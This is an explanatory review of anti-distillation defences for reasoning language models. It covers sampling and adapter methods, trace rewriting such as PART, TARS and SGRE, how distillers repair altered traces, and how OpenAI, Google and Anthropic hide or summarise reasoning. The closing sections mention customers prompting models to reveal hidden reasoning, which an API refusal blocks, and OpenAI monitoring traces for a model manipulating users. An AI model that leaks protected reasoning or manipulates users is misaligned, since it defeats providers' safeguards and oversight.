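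With an undefended teacher, which scored 87.2% on GSM8K, reweighting made almost no difference to the student's score of about 57%, so it seems to repair bad data rather than improve training in general. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher scored 82.1%, a passive student 34% and an adaptive one 52%. The defence lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. The adaptive student also scored almost 16 points higher than a passive student trained without the visibly broken traces.

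The paper's own defence uses a cheaper measure of value: the log of the teacher's probability for a response minus the log of the proxy's. The value is high when the teacher is much more confident than the proxy, which suggests that the teacher knows something a student doesn't. Substituting this into the provider's formula, and applying it one token at a time, gives

released probability ∝ (teacher probability)^(1−γ) × (proxy probability)^γ

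where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The method is called a product of experts because it multiplies the predictions of two models. It needs one forward pass of the proxy per token and no gradients at all.

In the example about the price of pens, the teacher gave "subtract", "apply" and "add" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose a proxy that is weaker at arithmetic gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. At γ = 0.65 and a temperature of 1, the released probabilities are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.26, so the wrong step, "add", is more than twice as likely as before. The defence partly replaces the teacher's probabilities with those of a weaker model, including its mistakes. But a language model would plausibly make these mistakes, so the text stays readable.

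The product of experts pulls the teacher towards the proxy, while DOGe pushes it away, yet both papers report weaker students. The product of experts has the clearer rationale, because at γ = 1 the provider would be releasing the proxy's own text, from which a student of similar ability has little to learn. But customers would then be paying for the teacher and receiving the proxy, so the method's usefulness depends on how much accuracy the teacher keeps at intermediate values of γ.

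On GSM8K at γ = 0.65, the teacher scored 81.6%, a loss of 5.6 points. The passive student scored 39% and the adaptive student 49%. The adaptive student did slightly worse than with antidistillation sampling, although the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. Generation took 1.64 times as long as with no defence, compared with 2.93 times for antidistillation sampling. On MATH, it took 2.33 times as long, compared with 3.85 times for antidistillation sampling.

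The experiments may make the product of experts look slightly better than it is. They cut off every trace at 1,024 tokens, and one of the undefended traces printed in the paper stops mid-sentence. The product of experts produces much shorter traces, so more of them will finish before the cutoff.

Traces from the product of experts were also easier to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and verify each step, and gave more high scores to the product of experts than to antidistillation sampling. A blind human rating of 30 traces agreed well with the model's. The product of experts was less sensitive to the choice of proxy. With the 1.5B proxy and the same γ, the teacher scored 78.0%, whereas antidistillation sampling needed a new λ to be usable.

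### Conflict-aware logit adapters

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* adds a small trainable module, called an adapter, to the end of the teacher. The adapter reads the teacher's internal state and adds a correction to each token's logit, while the teacher's own weights stay fixed. The adapter is trained with two objectives.

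The protection objective uses a degraded copy of the proxy, much as antidistillation sampling does. Each training step makes this copy by moving the proxy's weights slightly in the direction that worsens its predictions of the teacher's traces. The adapter then learns to shift the teacher towards the tokens that the copy rates as likely, focusing on positions where the copy's predictions are uncertain. The objective includes only the copy's 50 most likely tokens, a limit meant to exclude the very unlikely tokens that produce garbage under antidistillation sampling.

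The utility objective keeps the defended distribution close to the original teacher's over the teacher's 50 most likely tokens. It also keeps the defended distribution compatible with predictions from one of the teacher's middle layers, which tend to favour ordinary, fluent continuations.

The "conflict" is between these two objectives. Each has a gradient that gives the change in the adapter's weights it would need, and sometimes the two point in opposite directions, so that restoring the teacher's normal behaviour undoes the protection. A fixed balance between them works badly because the amount of conflict changes during training. The method therefore recalculates the weight on the protection gradient at every step:

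w = max(0, 0.5 − (g_u · g_a) / (g_a · g_a))

Here g_u is the utility gradient, g_a is the protection gradient, and the dot is the inner product. Suppose the adapter had only two weights, with g_a = (1, 0) and g_u = (−0.3, 1). The objectives conflict because the first entries have opposite signs. The formula gives w = 0.8, and the combined gradient is g_u + 0.8 g_a = (0.5, 1). With a fixed weight of 0.3, the first entry would have been 0 and the protection would have made no progress. If g_u had been (0.7, 1), the utility gradient alone would have advanced the protection enough, and w would be 0. The rule makes the smallest change to the utility gradient that gives the combined gradient a component along g_a at least half as long as g_a.

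The rule seems to help the defence. When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was about 65 to 67%, the student scored 34.2% with the rule and 42.0% without it, though each figure comes from a single run.

A provider can adjust the strength after training by multiplying the correction by δ, a number between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need to retrain for each setting as with DOGe. The main experiments used the same 7B teacher and Llama-3.2-3B student as before, with a 1.5B proxy that the provider needs only during training. On GSM8K, averaged over three runs:

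| Setting | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, τ = 0.9 | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| Adapter, δ = 0.25 | 89.4% | 56.1% |
| Adapter, δ = 0.75 | 83.0% | 52.2% |
| Adapter, δ = 0.80 | 79.9% | 47.7% |
| Adapter, δ = 0.85 | 68.2% | 39.2% |

The temperature also varied slightly between the adapter's settings. The lightest setting did not lower the teacher's score, but it lowered the student's by less than the usual variation between runs. At stronger settings, the teacher lost roughly one point for each point the student lost. Only the strongest setting pushed the student below 43.5%, its score before distillation, and it lowered the teacher's score by 21 points. Javaheri and colleagues also found that antidistillation sampling settings strong enough to hurt the student usually hurt the teacher badly.

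The adapter adds little to generation time. A batch of 64 responses took 31.5 seconds, compared with 25.8 for the undefended teacher and 89.2 for antidistillation sampling. Antidistillation sampling took only about 1.8 times as long per token as the undefended teacher, so it must also have written nearly twice as many tokens, probably because of its runs of repeated words.

The adapter's text was cleaner than antidistillation sampling's, especially at high strength. With teacher accuracy at about 79 to 80%, GPT-4o mini scored the fluency of the adapter's text at 87.5 out of 100, against 64.5 for antidistillation sampling. The adapter's text still had some artefacts, such as a stray "absurd" and, at the strongest setting, a trace made up of about a thousand blank lines. A blind manual check of 50 problems found complete and correct reasoning in 36 of the adapter's traces and 31 of antidistillation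 sampling's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The check didn't include the undefended teacher's traces, so it doesn't show how much sound reasoning either defence destroyed.

Filtering removes part of the protection. Discarding the 20% of traces that were most surprising to the untrained student raised the student's final score from 47.3% to 51.8% at δ = 0.80, and from 34.2% to 44.6% at δ = 0.85. The same filter made little difference against antidistillation sampling at most settings. The protection also varies with the student. At δ = 0.85, a Qwen2.5-3B student still reached 67.7%, about twice the Llama student's score in the same test and slightly above the defended teacher's own accuracy. The experiments did not include the reweighting attack from *The Distillation Game*, which would be a tougher test.

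### Which results can be compared

The table below gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K. Every row uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher.

| Defence | Tested in | Student | Teacher change | Student change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOGe | Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | +1.5 | −12.9 |
| DOGe | *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* | Llama-3.2-3B | −2.5 to −6.4 | −0.5 to −2.5 |
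| Antidistillation sampling | *The Distillation Game* | Llama-3.2-3B | −5.1 | −23 passive, −5 adaptive |
| Antidistillation sampling | *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* | Llama-3.2-3B | −4.9 | −1.2 |
| Product of experts | *The Distillation Game* | Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −18 passive, −7 adaptive |
| Conflict-aware adapter, δ = 0.75 | *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* | Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | −5.3 |

In the two rows for antidistillation sampling, the teacher, proxy and student were the same and the teacher lost almost the same accuracy, but a passive student lost 23 points in one paper and about 1 in the other. This gap is larger than any difference between the defences. The papers sampled at different temperatures (0.6 and 0.9) and used different values of λ, which may explain part of the gap. Until someone finds the cause, methods can be compared safely only within a paper.

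The first row is the hardest to use because its student is smaller than the others, and it's unclear whether that student started as a clean copy or an untrained model. The changes in the rows from *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* are relative to ordinary sampling at τ = 0.9, the closest thing that paper has to an undefended teacher.

The papers also report very different scores for the student before distillation. Llama-3.2-3B scores 43.5% on GSM8K in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* and 0.76% in *The Distillation Game*, probably because the raw model gets no help with the answer format in the latter. An adaptive student that reaches 49% despite the product of experts has therefore gained either about 6 points or about 48. A gain of 6 points would mean that the defence removed more than half of the benefit of distillation, while a gain of 48 would mean that it removed very little.

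### Steering the teacher's style

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a newer method that uses no proxy. It changes the teacher's writing style, but only for accounts that the provider suspects of distillation.

The method uses four styles: informal thinking aloud, a detour into an irrelevant problem, a wrong approach that is later corrected, and dense technical jargon. For each style, the teacher first solves 200 problems both normally and in that style. The method records the teacher's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) and averages the difference between the two sets. When the teacher answers a suspect request, the program adds this difference to the activations at chosen layers, which shifts the writing towards the style. A secret key and details of the request determine the style, so a distiller who repeats a question may see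 several.

With Gemma-3-12B as the teacher, a mixture of the four styles lowered most students' accuracy on GSM8K by 9 to 11%, and that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger student, by 6 to 7%. The method took few resources to run, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay report little loss of teacher accuracy. But they assume that the provider can already identify distillers. When they altered only half of the training responses, the student did about as well as with none altered, and the damage became clear only at 75% and above. An honest customer flagged by mistake would also get these detours without being told, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure that harm.

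The method also fails against a distiller who cleans up the traces. Light paraphrasing did not undo the damage, but when a 14B model rewrote the traces under a generic instruction to remove tangents and use plain language, students could again learn from them easily. The wandering, wrong-turn and jargon styles became especially good training data. Ngo and Chattopadhyay think this is because those traces are so long that a detailed solution remains after rewriting.

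## Rewriting the trace after the teacher has produced it

The defences described so far change the teacher's text during generation, so each altered token also affects everything that follows. A provider can avoid this by letting the teacher finish normally and editing the reasoning trace before the customer sees it. Four methods published between October 2025 and July 2026 do this. One mostly reorders the trace, two rewrite it in obscure language, and one deletes sentences from it.

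### What editing costs

In the pens example, the teacher works out a price of £13.50. An editor can then shuffle the working or delete half of it without changing the answer, as long as the editor copies the £13.50 across. The teacher's benchmark accuracy therefore doesn't fall, however badly the editor damages the reasoning. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, deleted up to 30 sentences from each trace on GSM8K. The teacher's accuracy stayed at 88.9%, but a judge model's average rating of the traces fell from 4.89 out of 5 to 1.06. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* calls this pattern of correct answers with spoiled reasoning "anti-distillation hacking".

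The provider also pays in time and computing. If the editor needs the whole trace, the customer can't watch the reasoning appear and has to wait while at least one more model runs. The extra work varies a lot:

- PART, by Ding and colleagues, uses an editor with 1.5 billion weights, which adds about 4% to the computing for a teacher like DeepSeek-R1. It edits a trace in segments, so a provider could probably release each segment as it is ready.
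- TARS (Thought Anchor Removals), by Hartman and colleagues, runs the teacher once more over the finished trace, which takes far less time than writing it.
- SGRE (Skeleton-Guided Reasoning Editing), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Answer-then-Edit*, roughly doubled the running time of a 7B teacher. It was still at least 1.85 times as fast as antidistillation sampling on the harder benchmarks. This is a different group from the one that developed DOGe.
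- The main experiments in Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used a 120B model to edit the text of a 7B teacher.

### PART: removing self-talk and moving conclusions forward

PART makes two changes. It turns phrases such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's see" into plain statements, and it moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that support it. On the pens problem, the result would look roughly like this:

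- Before: "Okay, let's see. 60 divided by 12 is 5 packs, and 5 times £3 is £15. Wait, is there a discount? £15 is above £10, so yes."
- After: "The order costs £15 before any discount. 60 divided by 12 is 5 packs, and 5 times £3 is £15. The discount applies. £15 is above £10."

The case for removing self-talk rests on the large corrections that unexpected tokens cause in training. For the scores the student gives to the possible next tokens, the squared size of the correction is

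Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y

where pᵢ is the probability the student gives to token i, and p_y is the probability it gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. If only two tokens are possible and the student gave the teacher's token 90%, the result is 0.02. If the student gave it 10%, the result is 1.62, or 81 times as much.

Ding and colleagues found that a student assigned low probability to many of the self-talk tokens in a teacher's traces. "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed less probable than the average token throughout training. These phrases therefore cause a disproportionate share of the corrections, and Ding and colleagues argue that removing them disrupts training while losing almost no information.

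The claim that self-talk carries almost no information is doubtful. "Wait" often marks the point where a model goes back to check its work, so a student that learns to write "Wait" may also be learning when to check. PART keeps the check but removes the word that triggers it. Although a human reader loses little, a student trained on the rewritten trace may not learn as well when to check its work.

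People can easily follow the reordered trace, just as they can follow a lemma stated before its proof. But a language model has to write out the steps before it reaches the answer, and a student trained on the reordered trace learns to write "£15" before it has done the multiplication.

To build the editor, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a set of traces and trained the 1.5B model to imitate the results. They then measured how much of the original survived the rewriting, with summaries of each segment as a comparison:

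- **Wording.** PART kept close matches for 91% of the original fragments, and the summaries for 18%. With the small editor in place of GPT-4o, PART kept 88%.
- **Meaning.** They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to find the closest match to each original trace. The match was the PART version 90.1% of the time and the summary 7.3% of the time.
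- **Human judgement.** They collected 31 questionnaires with four comparisons each. Most people found PART about as informative as the original and clearly more informative than the summary.

The wording test checks whether each fragment appears anywhere in the edited trace, so it doesn't measure order, which is one of the two things PART changes. The meaning test is also weak. On average, the summaries scored 0.889 for similarity to the original and PART scored 0.950, a small gap considering how much text the summaries drop. The questionnaire is better evidence, but only half of its 124 comparisons were between PART and the original.

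Ding and colleagues tested students from the Qwen2.5 family that were larger than those in earlier work. The scores below are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024 (a difficult high-school mathematics contest), a programming benchmark and graduate-level science questions.

| Student | Clean traces | PART traces | Loss in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 32.4% | 25.9% | 6.5 | 20% |
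| Math-7B | 49.9% | 42.3% | 7.7 | 15% |
| 7B-Instruct | 46.0% | 35.8% | 10.2 | 22% |
| 14B | 60.8% | 49.8% | 11.0 | 18% |
| 32B | 69.8% | 63.7% | 6.1 | 9% |

The largest student lost the smallest share of its score, and only 3 points on MATH-500. Even when trained on PART traces, it beat the 14B student trained on clean ones, so a distiller could offset the defence by training a bigger student. The results don't include the students' scores before distillation, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of distillation PART removed.

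Collecting more traces seems to help the distiller less than having clean ones. The Math-7B student averaged 43.6% after training on about 114,000 PART traces, but 49.9% after training on about 17,000 clean traces from a different collection.

### Trace rewriting: instructions against gradients

Ma and colleagues gave the editor the explicit aim of making the trace bad training material. They tried this with written instructions and with gradients.

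In the simplest version, a language model is instructed to rewrite the trace so that it is unhelpful for distillation while keeping the final answer. The optimised version searches for a better instruction. At each of five steps, one model proposes instructions and another uses each to rewrite 100 GSM8K traces. Ma and colleagues then train three small proxy students on the results and keep the instructions that most reduce the students' performance. The winning instruction is to use an esoteric, formal and densely technical vocabulary, "thereby obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience".

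The gradient version alters a trace's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside a model. Over ten small steps, it shifts them in the direction that increases a proxy student's loss, then replaces each one with the nearest real token. It leaves the final answer unchanged. One variant estimates how training on the altered trace would affect the proxy's performance on held-out problems, which takes a lot of computing. Another takes less computing and only makes the trace harder for the proxy to predict.

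Instructions worked much better than gradients. With the optimised instruction, Llama-3.2-3B scored 8.6% on GSM8K, compared with 57.7% after training on clean traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 13.6%, compared with 74.9%. Swapping single tokens had little effect. This method made 30 swaps per trace, choosing those expected to raise the proxy's loss most. Ma and colleagues suspect that 30 is too few, since the embedding method changed more than 100 tokens per trace on average. The gradient methods probably also did worse because they cannot remove a step from the reasoning, while a language model can rewrite the whole argument.

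Surprisingly, the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 points on GSM8K, 22 on MATH and up to 34.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ma and colleagues give these gains as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points. Their headline "61.3%" fall in student accuracy, for example, is the difference between 74.9% and 13.6%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gains to the rewriter correcting the teacher's mistakes. Consistent with this, accuracy didn't improve when the editor was the same size as the teacher. On GSM8K, it went from 88.8% to 88.1% when a 7B model edited the 7B teacher's traces, and from 93.5% to 93.3% when a 120B model edited a 120B teacher's traces. The gains came from having a much stronger model edit a weak teacher's traces, which a provider can't do for its best model. Some of the gain may come from finishing incomplete traces, since Ma and colleagues cut MATH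 and MMLU-Pro traces off at 2,048 tokens, and Hartman and colleagues found that about half of the same teacher's MATH traces reached that limit.

The protection works without a stronger editor, although a stronger one helps. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the loss was 49.1 points with the 120B editor and 27.5 with the 7B editor. When the teacher and editor were both 120B, the loss was 34.6 points.

On MMLU-Pro, students trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10%, the same as random guessing. This fall is smaller than it sounds, because Li and colleagues measured only 15 to 31% for the same students after training on clean traces from the same teacher.

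A judge model gave the optimised traces 3.83 out of 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability, close to 4.01 for the originals. These scores don't show that customers could follow them. The instruction is to write text that non-specialists will find unclear, and a language model that reads technical prose easily is a poor stand-in for a non-specialist. Ma and colleagues also use this editing step to embed watermarks.

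### Skeleton editing

SGRE hides the steps more systematically. A 3B model reduces the trace to a skeleton, a list of abstract steps and the dependencies between them. A program then merges neighbouring steps at random, and the teacher turns the result back into prose, with instructions to use dense, formal language and suppress explicit intermediate steps. The original final answer goes at the end.

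On GSM8K, this lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 66.3% to 19.0% and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 74.2% to 11.2%, while the teacher stayed at 90.7%. In the same tests, antidistillation sampling lowered the Llama student's accuracy to 28.4% but also lowered the teacher's by 19 points. DOGe left the Llama student at 61.9%. This was the second independent test in which DOGe gave little protection.

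The experiments suggest that missing steps do more damage than difficult vocabulary. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama student on the bare skeleton, without merged steps or obscure prose, its accuracy fell to 44.3%. Ma and colleagues asked their teacher to solve problems directly in the obscure style, with no separate editing stage, and students learned almost as well from this as from clean traces. The 7B teacher may have followed the style instruction badly. But in Ma and colleagues' main experiment, the rewritten traces helped students little more than bare answers did. Llama-3.2-3B scored 8.6% on GSM8K after training on the rewritten traces and 5.2% after training on answers alone.

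### TARS: deleting the sentences that steer the reasoning

A thought anchor is a sentence that has an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace and on the answer. The term comes from a 2025 paper by Bogdan and colleagues on how models reason. Many thought anchors contain no calculation, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", after which the trace may follow a different path.

TARS finds thought anchors by looking at the teacher's attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more or less weight to earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Attention has many parallel units called heads. Some heads, called receiver heads, repeatedly attend to the same few earlier sentences. The method has four steps:

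1. Using a set of sample traces, find the 32 heads whose attention is most concentrated on a few sentences. This happens once per teacher.
2. For each new trace, score every sentence by the attention it receives through these heads from sentences well after it.
3. Sort the sentences into types by keyword. "Wait" and "actually" indicate uncertainty, for example, while "alternatively" indicates planning.
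4. Delete up to k sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then planning, then self-checking, then everything else except the statement of the problem and the final answer. Within each type, delete the highest-scoring sentences first.

The type of a sentence therefore matters more than its attention score. TARS deletes a "wait" that hardly affects the trace before it deletes a calculation that the rest of the trace depends on. Deleting random sentences hurt students much less than TARS did, but this test doesn't separate the effect of the attention scores from that of the keywords. Deleting sentences by keyword alone might work about as well.

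Hartman and colleagues first checked that a student attends to the same sentences as the teacher. On MATH traces, the correlation between the two models' rankings of sentences was already 0.70 before distillation and rose to 0.78 after it.

On GSM8K and MATH, student accuracy generally fell as TARS deleted more sentences. It also fell with a larger teacher, Gemma 3 12B, on a harder mathematics set. But TARS did not weaken students on MMLU-Pro, and it barely affected Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, where that model scored very low even when trained on clean traces. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that TARS fails on reasoning that lacks the types of sentence it targets.

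### Why a defence should be hard to notice

Hartman and colleagues compare antidistillation to data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into someone else's training data. A victim who notices the examples can remove them, so poisoning works only if it goes unnoticed. Similarly, a distiller who recognises altered traces can filter them out, ask the question again or repair the text. Besides the usual aim of harming the student, Hartman and colleagues therefore limit how far the altered traces may differ from normal ones.

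Antidistillation sampling breaks this limit badly. On 2,470 MATH problems at λ = 0.11, 59.5% of its traces were degenerate, meaning they were mostly repetition or contained a long run of a single token, compared with 1.0% for the undefended teacher. About 41% of all tokens were repetition, and the longest run of a single token averaged 282 tokens. Such damage is easy to undo. Libon and colleagues deleted the repeated passages before training, without extra queries or knowledge of the defence, and the student's accuracy rose well above the level in the original tests.

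The evidence on the quality of DOGe's text is mixed. Hartman and colleagues show a DOGe trace containing the phrase "savings account vertical straight line", and Ma and colleagues' judge gave DOGe the lowest score of any method, 2.40 out of 5. Li and colleagues' judge, however, found its text nearly as natural as the original.

TARS also visibly damages the traces. The table shows the judge's scores and the perplexity of the rewritten traces relative to clean ones. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model.

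| Setting | MATH: judge (1–5) | MATH: perplexity | GSM8K: judge (1–5) | GSM8K: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean traces | 4.62 | 1.00 | 4.89 | 1.00 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.08 | 4.44 | 1.02 | 3.04 | 0.85 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.18 | 2.97 | 1.02 | 1.35 | 0.91 |
| TARS, k = 5 | 4.34 | 1.24 | 4.68 | 1.65 |
| TARS, k = 10 | 4.05 | 1.46 | 3.12 | 2.53 |
| TARS, k = 20 | 3.00 | 1.99 | 1.16 | 4.48 |

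Hartman and colleagues argue that TARS is harder to detect largely because its traces stay closer to the originals in vocabulary and meaning. But a distiller doesn't have the originals to compare against. A distiller can measure perplexity or ask a judge model, and both methods reveal TARS as k rises. TARS does pass a repetition check that antidistillation sampling fails.

They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the deletions make the distribution of traces diverge from that of normal text by at most k × m × log(1/γ), where k is the number of separate deletions, m is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account and γ is the lowest probability it gives to any token. This limit grows in proportion to the number of deletions, but it is far too loose to serve as a guarantee. With k = 10, m = 1,000 and γ = 0.001, it is about 69,000, which would not rule out near-certain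 detection.

Ding and colleagues, by contrast, present detectability as an advantage. Self-talk words made up 2.9% of the original traces but 0.4% of PART's, and a simple word count recognised 88.3% of altered traces while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones. They think this could help a provider identify copied models, but a distiller could also use the word count to find which traces need repair.

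### Informing a reader but not a student

In the strongest version of this claim, Ding and colleagues say that a trace can keep nearly all its information for people and still train a student badly. Across the four methods, though, protection seems to grow as information is lost. PART keeps about 90% of the fragments and lowers students' scores by 9 to 22%. SGRE and trace rewriting often lower small students' GSM8K scores by more than two-thirds, but they hide the intermediate steps that a reader would need to check the answer. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different students and benchmarks.

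The theory behind SGRE also counts against the claim. Li and colleagues based the method on cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists developed to explain why people learn badly from poorly presented material. SGRE adds the features that teachers should avoid according to the theory, such as indirect organisation and obscure wording. If the theory is right about people, these traces should be harder for human readers too. Li and colleagues used only a language model to judge naturalness, and the scores it gave fell by no more than 6.2%.

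Among these rewrites, PART's reordering has the strongest argument that it affects people and student models differently, because it is easier to read a conclusion before its reasoning than to write it first. But language models can read too, so a distiller can have one model read the reordered trace and write it out in the normal order, then train the student on the result.

### Paraphrase and repair

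The main objection to all four methods is that a capable language model can probably recover whatever a person can recover from an edited trace. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is likely to fail if it reveals enough to reconstruct an approximate trace. Libon and colleagues criticise PART, trace rewriting and an earlier version of Hartman and colleagues' work for assuming that the distiller trains on the text as it arrives.

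Ma and colleagues tested two distillers who adapt. One rewords the traces with Parrot, a paraphrasing tool from 2021, before training. The other uses a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps. Both ended up with worse students than a distiller who did not adapt. Ma and colleagues think paraphrasing further damaged the structure of the reasoning. But Parrot only rewords text, and a serious distiller would ask a strong model to restore the steps in plain language. That kind of clean-up defeated Ngo and Chattopadhyay's jargon style. It might also undo the jargon in trace rewriting, although the model would have to work out any steps the editor had removed.

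Hartman and colleagues tested a distiller who asks each MATH question four times and keeps the longest correct response, hoping that it has lost the least. With TARS at k = 10, a Gemma-3-1B student scored 11.9% with or without this selection. With antidistillation sampling, the selection raised the student's accuracy from 7.9% to 11.0%. A second attack, which also filtered out repetition, raised the antidistillation sampling student's accuracy from 7.9% to 10.5% but lowered the TARS student's to 9.0%. TARS resisted the attacks better, though the student trained on antidistillation sampling still scored lower than the TARS student after the first attack. All these scores are low, and each comes from a single training run.

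These attacks choose among damaged traces without repairing them. A distiller could instead ask a model to fill in the gaps. TARS first deletes sentences such as "Wait, let me check that". These contain no facts or calculations from the problem, so they should be among the easiest for another model to restore.

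## Hidden and summarised reasoning at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

A distiller who receives an edited trace still has a full-length text to repair. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead withhold the trace and return a summary of it, or no reasoning at all. OpenAI has done this since its first reasoning model, while Google and Anthropic showed complete traces until May 2025.

### OpenAI's decision for o1

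OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and explained in the launch post why it would hide the model's reasoning traces from customers. It first said that if a model writes its reasoning freely, the company can monitor the traces for signs that, for example, the model is trying to manipulate a user. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the traces to follow its content policies or please customers, since that would make them a less reliable record of the model's reasoning. But traces without that training can contain text that breaks the policies, and OpenAI did not want customers to read it.

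In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the conclusion of OpenAI's argument for hiding o1's reasoning trace. OpenAI said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace. It did not rank them or mention distillation in that passage. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on its reasoning work, which is the natural reading.

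OpenAI admitted that hiding the reasoning trace had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer, which also gave distillers more to collect. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of the trace. API developers paid for the reasoning tokens but did not receive the summary.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with the full reasoning trace visible. About two weeks later, OpenAI began showing longer summaries for its o3-mini model. OpenAI said that an extra step reviewed the raw trace, removed unsafe content and simplified difficult ideas. It added summaries to the API that April, with o3 and o4-mini.

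### Google and Anthropic change course in 2025

Google's first reasoning model, the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was released in December 2024 and displayed its raw thoughts in AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers. A Stanford-led team distilled it by fine-tuning a 32B Qwen model on 1,000 questions with traces from the Gemini model, and published the result, called s1, at the end of January 2025. In May, Google added "thought summaries" to its API and replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio with them. It presented the summaries as easier to read, with headings, key details and notes on tool use.

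Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it released the model in February 2025. *Extended thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, described the feature as offering transparency into Claude's "step-by-step thought process". If a safety system flagged a passage, Anthropic encrypted that passage and showed the rest. The company also warned at the time that visible reasoning could help people find ways round Claude's safeguards, and said it would reconsider whether to show reasoning in later models.

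Anthropic did so three months later, when it released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025 and the API began returning summaries. The Claude 4 edition of its *Extended thinking* said the summaries kept the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", but did not define misuse. According to the launch announcement, only about 5% of traces were long enough to need condensing, and the rest were shown in full. Those long traces probably came from the hardest questions, which would interest a distiller most.

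In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 began returning no readable reasoning unless the customer asked for it. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* gives the setting that restores the summary for Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), in *llm-anthropic 0.25*, records that his software for querying Claude gained a similar option on 16 April. Any customer can change this default, so it does very little to prevent distillation. Anthropic gives speed as the main benefit, since the answer starts sooner when the server doesn't send a summary first.

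### How a summary is made and billed

Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, explains that a different model from the one the customer chose writes the summary. The summarising model works on the trace as it arrives, so the summary can appear while the chosen model is still thinking. The chosen model never sees the summary. With Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the opening lines are more detailed to help developers adjust their prompts, while Mythos Preview's reasoning is summarised from the first token. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud service, warns that the summariser's instructions may change, so developers can't rely on a fixed format.

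Anthropic charges for every token of the original trace and nothing for the summary, so the token count on the bill doesn't match the text the customer receives. Willison found this frustrating when Claude 4 came out. Customers who turn the summary off get responses sooner but pay the same. Google also charges for the full thoughts behind its summaries.

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) uses the token counts that OpenAI reports for billing to compare the length of GPT-5.4 mini's hidden traces with the length of their summaries. Excluding requests that returned an empty summary, the median summary was about 592 tokens long, and the median ratio of trace length to summary length was about 4.2. At those values, a customer would be billed for roughly 2,500 tokens of reasoning but see only the 592-token summary. The summaries were also consistent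 in style, with 97% written in the first person and 93% divided into sections with bold headings.

Zhang and colleagues print one of these summaries in full. The question gives the vectors a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2) and asks for the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b. The summary gives a plan, which is to compute the two vectors, set up a proportion and solve the equations. It contains none of the numbers, and it garbles the first step as computing "k as a + b". However, the final answer below it shows all the algebra, including the result k = −1/3.

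In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary of its reasoning lists all three divisions leading to 21. The example is an illustration for developers, so real summaries may be less complete. On easy questions like this one, the full trace may contain little that the customer can't already see. The traces for harder questions contain more, such as failed approaches and the checks that exposed them.

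### What each interface returns in late 2026

The table shows what a developer receives through each API.

| Interface | Reasoning shown by default | Reasoning available on request | How reasoning carries over between requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Summary | Encrypted block, or a copy stored by OpenAI |
| Google Gemini | None | Summary | Encrypted "thought signature" |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and later models | None | Summary | Encrypted "signature" |
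| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models | Summary | Summary | Encrypted "signature" |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Full trace | Full trace | The customer already has the trace |

Javaheri and colleagues describe summaries as the deployed defence of GPT, Claude and Gemini models. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says users normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, and it calls the hidden trace "protected reasoning". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* confirms that the summaries in OpenAI's API are optional.

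Anthropic is also testing a setting that hides the reasoning but shows short progress notes between tool calls, such as a line about the file Claude will edit next. On Claude Fable 5 and several later models, the API may refuse a request to write out the model's internal reasoning in the response, and it labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic does this to try to stop customers from getting the trace through a prompt.

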